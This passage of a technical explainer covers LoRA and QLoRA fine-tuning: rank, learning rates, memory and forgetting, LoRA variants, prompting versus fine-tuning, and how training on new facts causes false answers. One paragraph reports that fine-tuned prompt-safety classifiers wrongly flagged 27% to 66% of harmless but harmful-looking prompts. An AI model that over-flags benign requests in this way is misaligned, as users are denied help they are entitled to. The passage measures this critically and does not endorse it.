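where ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. W gets no update. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so B × A is zero and the model initially behaves exactly like the original. The formulas show why only one of the two starts at zero. With B at zero, A's gradient is zero, but B's isn't, so B changes in the first step and A can follow in the second. If both started at zero, both gradients would stay at zero and the adapter would never learn anything.

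After training, the developer can merge the adapter by computing W + (α / r)BA once and storing the result. The merged model has the same size and speed as the original, and subtracting the same product recovers W. If the developer keeps the adapter separate instead, the software computes both Wx and the correction, then adds them. This takes slightly more work per token but lets several adapters share one copy of the model.

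### Memory and a compressed base

Training needs memory for more than the weights. It stores a gradient for each trained number, and Adam, the usual training algorithm, also keeps two running averages for each, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. Software often stores these values at higher precision than the weights. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, assume 2 bytes for each original weight and 4 bytes for every other value:

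| Held in memory | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 16, on a 4-bit base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 33.6 MB | 33.6 MB | 8.4 MB |
| Adapter | none | 0.5 MB | 0.5 MB |
| Gradients | 67.1 MB | 0.5 MB | 0.5 MB |
| Adam's running averages | 134.2 MB | 1.0 MB | 1.0 MB |
| Total | about 235 MB | about 36 MB | about 10 MB |

The table leaves out the memory both methods need for each layer's intermediate results, so the saving for a whole model is smaller. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues reduced training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

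The last column shows the idea behind QLoRA, which Dettmers and colleagues introduced in 2023. With LoRA, most of the remaining memory holds frozen weights. QLoRA compresses these by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values (16 with four bits). Frozen weights can be stored this coarsely because they get no updates. The adapter keeps its higher precision, since rounding would erase most of the small updates made in training. Rounding makes the base model slightly less accurate, but the adapter trains on top of the rounded weights and can correct some of the error.

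Evidence on whether QLoRA matches full fine-tuning is mixed. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier results. Dettmers and colleagues found that the two methods scored equally on a broad knowledge test for Llama models with 7 to 65 billion weights, while Ivison and colleagues found that QLoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on Llama 2 models across several tests.

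### How much an adapter can learn

Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning. On a standard set of language tasks, RoBERTa, a small model, averaged 87.2 with an adapter of 0.3 million numbers and 86.4 when all 125 million weights were trained. Those tasks were fairly easy. Biderman and colleagues chose harder ones, programming and mathematics. They trained Llama 2 7B either by continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or by supervised fine-tuning on question-and-answer sets of 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics.

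When trained on 20 billion tokens of raw code, a fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems. The best LoRA model, at rank 256, solved 22.4%, about what full fine-tuning had reached after 4 billion tokens. Rank made a large difference when models were trained on the smaller set of coding questions. After four passes through the data, LoRA solved 35.8% at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256, which equalled the best result of full fine-tuning. In mathematics, rank 64 was enough to come close to full fine-tuning, with 62.4% compared with 64.2%.

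In *LoRA Without Regret*, Schulman (2025) and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab looked for a general rule to predict when LoRA performs worse than full fine-tuning. The firm has an interest in the answer because its Tinker service trains LoRA adapters for customers. The researchers varied the rank from 1 to 512, tried a range of learning rates, and compared losses, which give smoother curves than scores on sampled answers. On small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, LoRA matched full fine-tuning in both final loss and number of examples needed. When a dataset exceeded an adapter's capacity, the loss kept falling, but more slowly than with full fine-tuning.

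Schulman estimates capacity in bits. Earlier experiments with artificial data found that networks can store about 2 bits per trained number. A typical training text has a loss of about 1 bit per token in the first pass, so memorizing it takes at most about 1 bit per token. Based on these estimates, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* suggests a rough rule that, for supervised training, an adapter should have at least as many trained numbers as the answers have tokens.

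Suppose the help desk firm has 33,486 labelled tickets, as many as Gupta used for training, and each approved answer has 40 tokens, for a total of about 1.3 million tokens. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million numbers, so even the smallest rank meets the rule, and Tinker's default rank of 32 leaves ample room. Baseten (2025), a firm that hosts models, tested a larger job, writing clinical notes, and found that ranks 1 and 4 fell behind at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above kept up. At about 1,000 output tokens per example, that job has 30 million tokens and would need about rank 10 on Llama 3.1 8B under the rule.

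The rule also explains Biderman and colleagues' results on raw code. Each unit of rank adds about 2.5 million trained numbers to Llama 2 7B, so even rank 256 has only 640 million for 20 billion tokens. The rule doesn't explain their results on coding questions, where rank 64 had about 160 million numbers for 73 million tokens and still scored 8 percentage points lower than rank 256. Schulman says he can't yet make accurate forecasts from his estimates. A developer with a difficult task should therefore test a higher rank even when a low one seems sufficient by this count.

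There are two explanations for why low ranks work. Hu and colleagues proposed that the weight changes needed for a new task are themselves low-rank. However, Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning during continued pretraining on code produced changes with ranks 10 to 100 times higher than those of typical adapters. They note that a low-rank solution might still exist, even if full fine-tuning doesn't usually find it. Thinking Machines Lab considers the low rank itself unimportant. It argues that the model usually has to absorb little information during fine-tuning, so a small set of adjustable numbers is enough as long as it reaches the right parts of the model. This explanation fits the evidence better because it also predicts that LoRA will fail on very large datasets.

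### Settings that decide whether LoRA works

Poor settings can make LoRA look worse than it is. One setting is which matrices get an adapter. Besides attention, each layer of a standard language model has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. The MLPs contain most of the weights, but Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices for simplicity, and many developers copied them.

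Schulman found that attention-only adapters learned worse than adapters on the whole model, even on small datasets and even when a higher rank gave them as many trained numbers. Biderman and colleagues had already traced most of LoRA's gains on code to the MLP matrices. Schulman tentatively suggests that, early in training, the layers with the most weights have the most influence on how a correction for one token carries over to others, so leaving them out changes learning from the start.

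This may help explain a weak result from the previous section. The adapters that Park, Ramamurthi and Terry trained to make Mistral 7B give short answers had 3,407,872 numbers each. Rank 8 on two of the four attention matrices in each layer would give exactly that count, as would rank 4 on all four. An adapter that also covered the MLPs would not match it.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the numbers, matters even more. Schulman found that the best rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and a fit to 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a factor of 9.8. He has no satisfactory theory for why. For runs of under about 100 steps, he suggests a factor of 15, because B starts at zero and learning is slow until B has grown. Thinking Machines Lab warns that developers often keep their old rate when they switch to LoRA and then conclude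 that LoRA works poorly.

The factor α / r controls how much the best learning rate depends on the rank. B × A is a sum of r products, one for each column of B and the matching row of A. If the rank doubles, twice as many products change the weights in a similar direction in the first steps, and dividing by r cancels this increase. This fits Schulman's finding that one learning rate suits nearly all ranks when α stays fixed. Biderman and colleagues recommend setting α to twice the rank, which keeps the factor at 2. At rank 256, they got clearly better results with α at 512 than at 32, whatever the learning rate.

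The model-sharing platform Hugging Face has a guide, *LoRA Without Regret*, that takes its title from Schulman's. Its sample code sets α to 16 and the rank to 256. The resulting factor of 1/16 is 32 times smaller than Biderman and colleagues' factor. The sources don't show which convention is better. Since α and the learning rate act together, a developer should take both from the same recipe and then test several learning rates.

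Batch size, the number of examples the training program averages over before each step, may also cause problems. In some of Schulman's runs, large batches raised LoRA's loss more than full fine-tuning's, and a higher rank didn't help. He attributes this to training a product of two matrices, which responds differently to each step than a single matrix does. Hugging Face recommends batches of fewer than 32 examples, a threshold that Schulman's article doesn't give.

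### Computation per pass

LoRA also skips part of the arithmetic. For a matrix with N rows and N columns, processing one token in full fine-tuning takes three operations of N² multiplications each:

1. Multiply the input by W to get the layer's output.
2. Multiply the error signal by W to pass it back to the previous layer.
3. Combine the input and the error signal into a gradient for every weight.

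LoRA needs the first two but replaces the third with work on A and B, which takes 6Nr multiplications. The total is 2N² + 6Nr multiplications instead of 3N². With N at 4,096 and r at 16, that is 33.9 million instead of 50.3 million, or 67% as many.

Schulman calculated this ratio of about two thirds rather than measuring it, and the calculation leaves out the attention scores, which can account for much of the computation in long texts. Measured speeds vary, so LoRA saves memory more reliably than time. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues processed 43.1 tokens per second on each graphics processor with LoRA and 32.5 with full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA tended to be slower than full fine-tuning in standard software at the same batch size.

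### Why rank 1 can be enough for reinforcement learning

Schulman found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, even at rank 1. He had expected this based on how much information the training signal contains.

To update a model, common reinforcement learning methods multiply the direction of change that would make an attempt more likely by a number that measures how much better or worse than usual the attempt scored. The program computes the direction from the model's own text, so only the number contains information about what the developer wants. If the number can take just two values, such as pass and fail, an attempt supplies at most 1 bit of that information, however long the text is.

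The actual amount can be smaller. When a model passes half the time, each result supplies a full bit. When it passes 10% of the time, the average is 0.47 bits. When it always fails, as on the help-desk ticket where all four attempts fail, the results supply no information.

In one experiment, Schulman trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, which provided at most about 320,000 bits of information. The rank-1 adapter had about 3 million trained numbers, enough to hold about 6 million bits at 2 bits each. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on 5.3 million attempts, which provided at most about one bit each, and a low-rank adapter could hold that much too.

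A supervised example provides far more information, because every token of the approved answer is part of the target. Schulman limits the argument to methods that update in this way, since others might learn more from each attempt. The argument shows only that a small adapter can hold enough information. Only experiments can show whether a low-rank change can produce the wanted behavior.

Hugging Face repeated the rank-1 test with a different model, SmolLM3-3B. Over 500 steps of mathematics training, the LoRA reward curve matched the full fine-tuning curve. The comparison uses scores during training, so it doesn't show how the two models would do on new problems.

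In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained far fewer numbers than a rank-1 LoRA adapter uses. Their method, TinyLoRA, trains a short list of numbers that set how strongly to apply some fixed matrices, and many layers share the list. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and chose the best learning rate for each adapter size.

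| Trained numbers | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen numbers take up 26 bytes. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning needs to train more numbers than this because the loss weights every detail of an example equally. From an approved help-desk reply, the model has to learn both the right category and one particular way of thanking the sender. When the model is trained on scored attempts instead, wording that doesn't affect the score varies at random, and its effects cancel out over many samples.

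The result also bears on the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds ability. A method for solving word problems can't fit in 26 bytes, so the training must mostly have made the model use abilities it already had. Morris and colleagues point out that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in their initial training, and Llama models needed more trained numbers to do as well. Training 13 numbers on harder mathematics raised the 7B model's average over six tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, while full fine-tuning raised it to 55.2%. Reaching 87% of full fine-tuning's improvement took 196 numbers. So the smallest adapters work best when the base model is already close to solving the task.

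### Equal scores, different weights

Two models can do equally well on the new task and still differ on others. Fine-tuning often weakens skills that the training data didn't cover, an effect researchers call forgetting. Biderman and colleagues measured it with tests of common sense and school science. After training on coding questions, the fully fine-tuned model scored 41.4% on these tests, and the rank-64 LoRA model scored 50.9%.

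At rank 256, LoRA learned as much about coding as full fine-tuning did and still forgot less, so learning less could explain only part of that difference. LoRA also kept more variety in the programs the model wrote. In mathematics, the advantage nearly disappeared, with scores of 56.7% for rank 256 and 55.9% for full fine-tuning after 16 passes.

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in the weights. They used the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts. Each part responds to one direction in the input, multiplies it by a strength, and sends the result in one direction in the output. Sorting the parts by strength shows what the matrix mainly does.

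Full fine-tuning made small changes to the strongest parts of the original weight matrix. LoRA often added new, strong parts whose directions were unlike any in that matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these parts intruder dimensions and found them in Llama 2 7B at ranks up to 256. At rank 2,048, a LoRA model trained on mathematics had none and looked much like the fully fine-tuned one.

Intruder dimensions were associated with forgetting but had no clear relation to accuracy on the new task. To test whether they caused the forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened them after training. In a Llama model trained on mathematics, reducing the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength lowered accuracy by 0.1% and forgetting by a third. Weakening original parts of similar strength made forgetting worse, which supports the view that the intruders caused forgetting.

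LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning in most of the comparisons, even when both reached the same accuracy. But high learning rates produced many intruder dimensions, and some of the LoRA models trained that way forgot more than the fully fine-tuned one. Keeping α at 8 for every rank, instead of setting it to twice the rank, gave the same task scores but more forgetting. A developer who tunes these settings only by accuracy on tickets could therefore pick a model that has forgotten more than another with the same score.

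LoRA's advantage reversed when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Each round added new intruder dimensions, and the LoRA models lost earlier skills faster than the fully fine-tuned one, with the lowest ranks doing worst. RoBERTa is small and old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models. Still, a firm that updates its help-desk assistant every month has reason to train each new adapter from the original model on all the data, instead of merging one update on top of another.

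A penalty during training can reduce forgetting further. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) describes a LoRA variant that estimates which changes would hurt the model's old skills and penalizes those most. The model trained with ordinary LoRA lost a substantial part of its earlier performance, and the simplest version of the penalty recovered about 4 percentage points. A stronger penalty protected more of the old skills, but the model learned the new task more slowly or learned less of it.

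### LoRA variants

Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to LoRA. PiSSA starts A and B from the strongest parts of the original matrix instead of from random numbers and zeros. DoRA trains the size and direction of the weight changes separately. *LoFT* (Tastan, Laskaridis and colleagues, 2025) changes the training algorithm to imitate full fine-tuning more closely.

LoFT starts from a flaw in the way LoRA takes a step. When B changes by b and A changes by a in the same step, the product becomes

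(B + b)(A + a) = BA + bA + Ba + ba

The last term has no counterpart in full fine-tuning. LoFT removes it by updating only one of the two matrices at a time. It also rescales the gradients so that each step comes as close to a full fine-tuning step as the low rank allows. After each step, it converts Adam's running averages, because they were computed from gradients taken when the other matrix had different values.

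At rank 16, LoFT had the best average on eight common-sense tests:

| Model | LoRA | DoRA | LoFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 73.6% | 71.1% | 76.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.6% |

LoFT used up to 26% more memory than LoRA, though a simpler version kept the increase below 6% and lost only about 0.1 percentage points. The large gap on Llama 2 is suspicious because ordinary LoRA did worse there than on the older Llama model. This could come from a learning rate poorly suited to LoRA.

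Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, tested this kind of explanation. They reviewed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. They then compared ordinary LoRA with nine variants, including LoFT, DoRA and PiSSA, and searched for the best rate for each. These are some of their results for Gemma 3 1B in mathematics:

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
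|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.1% |

A researcher who tested only one of the two lower learning rates would have concluded that PiSSA was much better, while one who tested only the highest would have favored LoRA. When each method uses its best learning rate, their results differ by 0.2 percentage points, which is within the variation between repeated runs. PiSSA needs a lower rate because the loss curves more sharply around its starting point, so smaller steps are enough to overshoot.

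On Qwen3 0.6B, all ten methods scored within 0.84 percentage points of each other. Lee and colleagues tested only four variants on larger models. At rank 128, the biggest gap was 1.8 points, on Llama 2 13B. When they varied the rank on Gemma 3 1B, the gap reached 2.15 points, in coding at rank 4. They didn't include LoFT in those larger tests, and they didn't measure forgetting, on which variants may still differ. They also mention but didn't test LoRA-One, whose developers reported a gain of about 2% after a thorough search of learning rates. Most developers would use their time better by trying several learning rates with ordinary LoRA than by adopting a new variant.

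### A controlled test of equivalence

The same problem affects comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) designed a test to avoid it in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*. They trained a model with 400 million weights on 29,095 examples to label users' prompts as safe or unsafe, using either full fine-tuning or a rank-16 adapter on every attention and MLP matrix. They ran each method 15 times with different random starts. Before the first run, they decided to call the methods equivalent only if the plausible range for the difference lay within 2 percentage points of zero.

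| Learning rates | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | LoRA's lead | 90% interval for LoRA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen in advance | 82.57% | 84.63% | −2.06 | −2.95 to −1.17 |
| Chosen by the same search | 84.45% | 84.07% | +0.37 | 0.00 to +0.75 |

With the learning rates chosen in advance, full fine-tuning was ahead, but the interval crossed the 2-point limit, so the test was inconclusive. With the rates found by search, the two methods were equivalent. The search lowered both rates to a quarter of their original values, which kept LoRA's rate at ten times that of full fine-tuning, as Schulman recommends. The original ratio was therefore right, but both rates were too high. On the data used for the search, the original rates lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 percentage points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. LoRA can match full fine-tuning on such a task, but a poorly chosen learning rate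 hurts its results more.

Alderete and colleagues also tested a decoder, which writes text one token at a time as chat models do, but they didn't tune the rates for it. Full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2.7 to 2.8 points when the training target was only a label. Adding a one-sentence reason after the label raised LoRA's accuracy by 4 points and closed the gap. A meaningless sentence of the same length didn't help, so the benefit came from the content of the reasons.

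Both training methods produced models that often flagged harmless prompts as unsafe when they looked harmful, a weakness the accuracy figures don't show. On a separate collection of such prompts, the trained models wrongly flagged between 27% and 66%. A model with 8 billion weights that was prompted but not fine-tuned flagged 2% to 3%.

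## Learning from examples in the prompt or in training

A firm with 30 labelled tickets can paste them into the prompt or train the model on them. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers disagreed about which method makes better use of the same examples, mostly because their comparisons held different factors constant.

### Early comparisons

Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, fine-tuned T0, a model with 11 billion weights, on 20 to 70 examples per task. They compared it with GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and got its examples in the prompt. T0's median accuracy over nine datasets was 72.4%, and GPT-3's was 66.6%. But T0 already scored 66.9%, about the same as GPT-3, with no examples at all, because its makers had fine-tuned it on a wide mix of other tasks. Fine-tuning it on the examples for each task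 added 5.5 points.

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, compared fine-tuning with prompting on the same seven OPT models, which have 125 million to 30 billion weights. The models got 16 examples, either in the prompt or as training data. One task was to judge whether a sentence follows from another. The harder test pairs share words but differ in meaning, as in "The manager thanked the technician" and "The technician thanked the manager", so a model that relies on word overlap gets them wrong. With one of the training datasets, fine-tuning scored 12 percentage points higher than prompting on these pairs at 6.7 billion weights and 11 points higher at 13 billion, but prompting scored 2 points higher at 30 billion. Earlier studies had concluded that prompting generalizes better, but most had compared a prompted GPT-3 with fine-tuned models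 hundreds of times smaller.

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) tested longer prompts in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, using a version of Llama 2 7B that accepts 80,000 tokens. Going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points over five classification tasks. With few examples, prompting generally beat a LoRA adapter trained on the same examples, and on most tasks LoRA never caught up, even with more data. Full fine-tuning usually scored highest, but only with far more examples than fit in the prompt. LoRA's weak results call for some caution because its performance depends heavily on the learning rate.

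| Study | Models | Examples | Passes through the training data | Which use scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Different: 11 billion weights trained, 175 billion prompted | 20 to 70 | About 114 to 400 | Training |
| Mosbach and colleagues | Same, up to 30 billion weights | 16 | 40 | Training at 6.7 and 13 billion weights, otherwise close |
| Bertsch and colleagues | Same family, 7 billion weights | Up to about 2,000 in the prompt | Until results levelled off | Prompting with few examples, full fine-tuning with many more |

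The number of passes over the training examples matters because it determines how many times the weights change. With 16 examples in batches of eight, one pass changes the weights twice, while 40 passes change them 80 times. Ghosh and colleagues point out that some studies that favored prompting had trained for between one and five passes. When the team repeated the examples in a prompt, results got worse.

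The choice and order of examples also affect how accurate prompting is. On a set of bank customers' questions with 77 labels, Bertsch and colleagues compared random examples with the ones most similar to the question. Choosing similar ones raised accuracy by 51.5 percentage points with a single example in the prompt, but by only 4.9 points with 1,500. In another test, with 1,169 examples, grouping those with the same label together lowered accuracy by 25.7 points. Bertsch and colleagues think the model mostly looks up examples that resemble the new case rather than working out a general rule from all of them. Accuracy hardly fell when they stopped examples far apart in the prompt from influencing one another, which supports this view. A help desk with thousands of old tickets can save money by searching for a few similar tickets each time and putting only those in the prompt.

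Examples can also make results worse. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on whether contract clauses contain a promise not to sue. With a standard prompt that included examples, the model answered "yes" 98.7% of the time and got 53.9% right. With only the rule and the clause, it got 92.9% right. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), one model's score for sorting news articles rose from 0.525 to 0.865 with a single example, then fell nearly to its original level with eight. A developer should therefore test a prompt without examples before concluding that a model can't do a task.

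### Learning a pattern

Ghosh and colleagues tried to hold everything relevant equal. They used 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, and they invented languages so that no model could have met the material before. Rules generate every valid string in such a language. These are three building blocks from one of them, with new names:

```
P = 3 1     or  1 2 3
Q = 6 5     or  6 4 5
R = 9 8 7   or  8 7
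```

One larger rule joins the blocks in the order Q P R or P Q R. That allows 16 strings, such as 6 5 3 1 8 7. The complete language has several layers of rules like this. A typical string has a probability of about 1 in 8.4 million, so a model can't succeed by memorizing strings.

Ghosh and colleagues gave the models between 1 and 1,024 valid strings, either as a prompt or as training data, with no instructions. They then tested how well the models distinguished new valid strings from invalid ones that differed from a valid string by one token. The score is the chance that a random valid string gets a higher probability than a random invalid one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The researchers chose the best number of passes for training and the best number of repetitions for the prompt.

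Every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512. With at most 32 strings in the prompt, average scores ranged from 0.78 for the Qwen family to 0.59 for Llama 3. With the same number of strings, fine-tuning scored higher than prompting for most models, and the gap widened as the number of strings increased. Prompting scored almost as high as fine-tuning for Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B.

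Then Ghosh and colleagues changed one to five of the original language's rules and tested the models on the altered languages without new examples. Fine-tuning and prompting tied, and both did well only on the language closest to the original. Prompting was also more sensitive to which tokens made up the language, and did worst with tokens that had barely occurred in the models' initial training. This could matter for a firm whose tickets are full of unusual product codes. The experiments used only base models and full fine-tuning, so they don't show how LoRA or a model trained to follow instructions would compare.

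### Drawing conclusions from facts

A help desk also needs facts, and employees ask about them from different directions. If the firm's documents say "The Oslo team maintains the badge printers", one employee may ask what the Oslo team maintains, and another may ask who maintains the badge printers. Models trained on a fact in one direction often can't answer in the other, a failure Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the reverse has to follow from the original, so swapping the names isn't always enough. For example, the valid reversal of "A is heavier than B" is "B is lighter than A".

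Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They gave the model invented facts, which it couldn't have known, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. One set, from Berglund and colleagues, described fictional celebrities. For some of them, the training text always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In the test, the model was given the description and had to pick the name from four options.

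The model was almost always right with the whole set in the prompt but almost always wrong after ordinary fine-tuning, even though guessing would have got a quarter of the answers right. Fine-tuning failed because training on this sentence raises p(description | name), but the question depends on p(name | description), which never enters the loss. For other celebrities in the set, the training text did put names after descriptions, so the fine-tuned model had learned to produce those names and gave them higher probability whatever the question was. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can use attention to find the description and copy the name next to it.

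The advantage of prompting was smaller on other tests. With 100 comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", prompting still beat ordinary fine-tuning, but less clearly. The nonsense words may partly explain this, because prompting also did much worse on the celebrity test when the researchers replaced the names with nonsense.

Another test used syllogisms. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model should conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance, but prompting did much better. The fine-tuned model may have relied on word association, which happens to give the right answer for some kinds of syllogism.

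The last test came closest to a real collection of documents. Lampinen and colleagues wrote 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense names but realistic relationships. This time the fine-tuned model got some reversals right, because other statements in the articles supported the same conclusion. Prompting was still moderately better overall, even though the prompt held only an eighth of the articles. Both methods did poorly on questions about what followed from a category's parent category when that was the only fact the articles gave about it.

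These results are compatible with those of Ghosh and colleagues because the two studies test different tasks. Training on strings from a language directly raises the probability of new strings from that language, since they resemble the training strings. A reversed fact, however, is a conclusion that the training text never states. Sorting tickets into categories mostly resembles the first task, while answering questions about who maintains what mostly resembles the second. Lampinen and colleagues also ran a small test closer to the first task, in which the model had to apply an invented procedure to mathematical expressions. Prompting did better with few examples but barely improved with more, while fine-tuning kept improving.

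### Adding the conclusions to the training data

If a model learns only what its training text states, a developer can add text that spells out more of what the original implies. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model generate such text in two ways. It rephrased and reversed each sentence in isolation, and it also took the whole training set together with one document and wrote down what followed from combining that document with the rest. They then fine-tuned on the original data and the generated text together.

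For the Oslo team, one added sentence might be "The badge printers are the responsibility of the Oslo team". If another document says that the team closes at four, another might be "Nobody repairs badge printers after four". The model draws these conclusions once, with the documents in its prompt, and training then lets it use them without the documents. Context distillation, which trains a model to answer as it would with a given prompt, uses a similar idea.

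Fine-tuning with the added text did about as well as prompting on the celebrity tests. It did better than prompting on the nonsense comparisons, on the syllogisms overall, and in many of the tests on the 2,200 articles. Questions about categories with only one stated fact remained hard. Splitting the expanded documents into separate sentences for training also helped. When a document says the same thing several times, the earlier versions make the later ones easy to predict, so the model learns less from the later ones.

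With a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, prompting did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. Fine-tuning with the added text still improved results. The advantage of putting facts in the prompt therefore depends on how well the model uses them, and current models are much better at this than Gemini 1.5 Flash was.

### Why new facts can cause false answers

Training on unfamiliar facts can also damage what a model already knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first checked which facts Google's PaLM 2-S model knew. They asked each question with ten different sets of examples, sampled many answers, and counted the fact as unknown if none was right. They then fine-tuned the model on various mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on questions that weren't in the training data.

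The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy on other questions fell as it learned them. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the known and unknown facts the model has learned so far, each as a share of the training set. Suppose half the training facts are unknown. If training stops when the model has learned all the known facts and a tenth of the unknown ones, K is 0.5 and U is 0.05, and the formula gives an accuracy of 40.1%. If training continues until the model has learned the remaining unknown facts too, the formula gives 36.4%.

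The damage was far greater when the training data contained only unknown facts. Accuracy on facts the model had known well fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. Either stopping early or removing the unknown facts from the data avoided most of the harm. The advice to train for many passes suits learning patterns, but more passes also increase the damage from unfamiliar facts.

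Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on open models and looked for the cause. They trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested the models on other facts they had known well. These are results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B:

| What training could change | New facts learned | Other known facts still right |
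|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| MLP weights only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention weights only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, with no new facts in the data | not applicable | 95.8% |

Fine-tuning did little harm unless it introduced new facts. Training only the attention weights taught the model how to answer such questions but almost none of the new facts. The weakness Schulman found in attention-only adapters may therefore be useful to a developer who wants to teach a format without changing the model's knowledge.

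Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for why a model forgets old facts when it is taught new ones. The model might run out of room for facts, it might learn a habit of answering whether or not it knows, or new facts might interfere with similar old ones. To test these, they taught the model invented facts about things named with either realistic names or random codes. After learning that "Bergadena", a made-up city, is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the names were codes such as "Loc_fcfb42", it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. Neither lack of room nor a habit of answering would make the names matter so much, so interference is the best explanation of the three. This also suggests that a firm fine-tuning a model on facts about its servers risks more of these errors if the servers are named after cities than if they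 are numbered.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that models gave more false answers when all the training data on one type of fact was new to the model, and that this mattered more than the overall share of new facts. Training on new knowledge weakened the model's attention to the key names in a question. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes studies that found the same problem beyond quiz questions, in longer answers and in ordinary instruction data.

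If a developer needs the model to learn new facts, a KL penalty can limit the loss of accuracy on facts it already knew. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts for one pass, saved a copy, and then penalized the model for moving away from that copy's output probabilities as it learned the rest. Accuracy on the other known facts fell by about 2 percentage points from its peak, compared with 15 in ordinary training, and the model learned the new facts almost as well. The alternatives they tried, including LoRA at several ranks, left accuracy on known facts at 78% to 84%, while the penalty kept it at 91%. So although LoRA tends to cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning, it gave little protection here.

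### Training on documents or retrieving them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and puts them in the prompt. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared RAG with training on news from 2024. It tested three older models with 7 billion weights each, and the news was too recent to be in their original training data. Each question had four options and required the model to combine several facts.

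| Model | No added knowledge | Trained on the raw text | Retrieved passages in the prompt | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B Instruct | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

Some of the gain in the last column probably came from learning how the questions worked rather than learning facts from the passages. Different language models wrote the training and test questions, but both used the same passages. The fine-tuned models also learned to choose among options, so they may have learned what right options tend to look like. Their LoRA adapters covered only two of the attention matrices in each layer, and in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, training attention alone taught a model almost no new facts.

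The same settings put training on raw text at a disadvantage. The learning rate was 0.00001, a fifth of what Kaplan and colleagues used for full fine-tuning, although LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning. The table is therefore evidence that retrieval beats a weak attempt at training on documents, but not that it beats every attempt.

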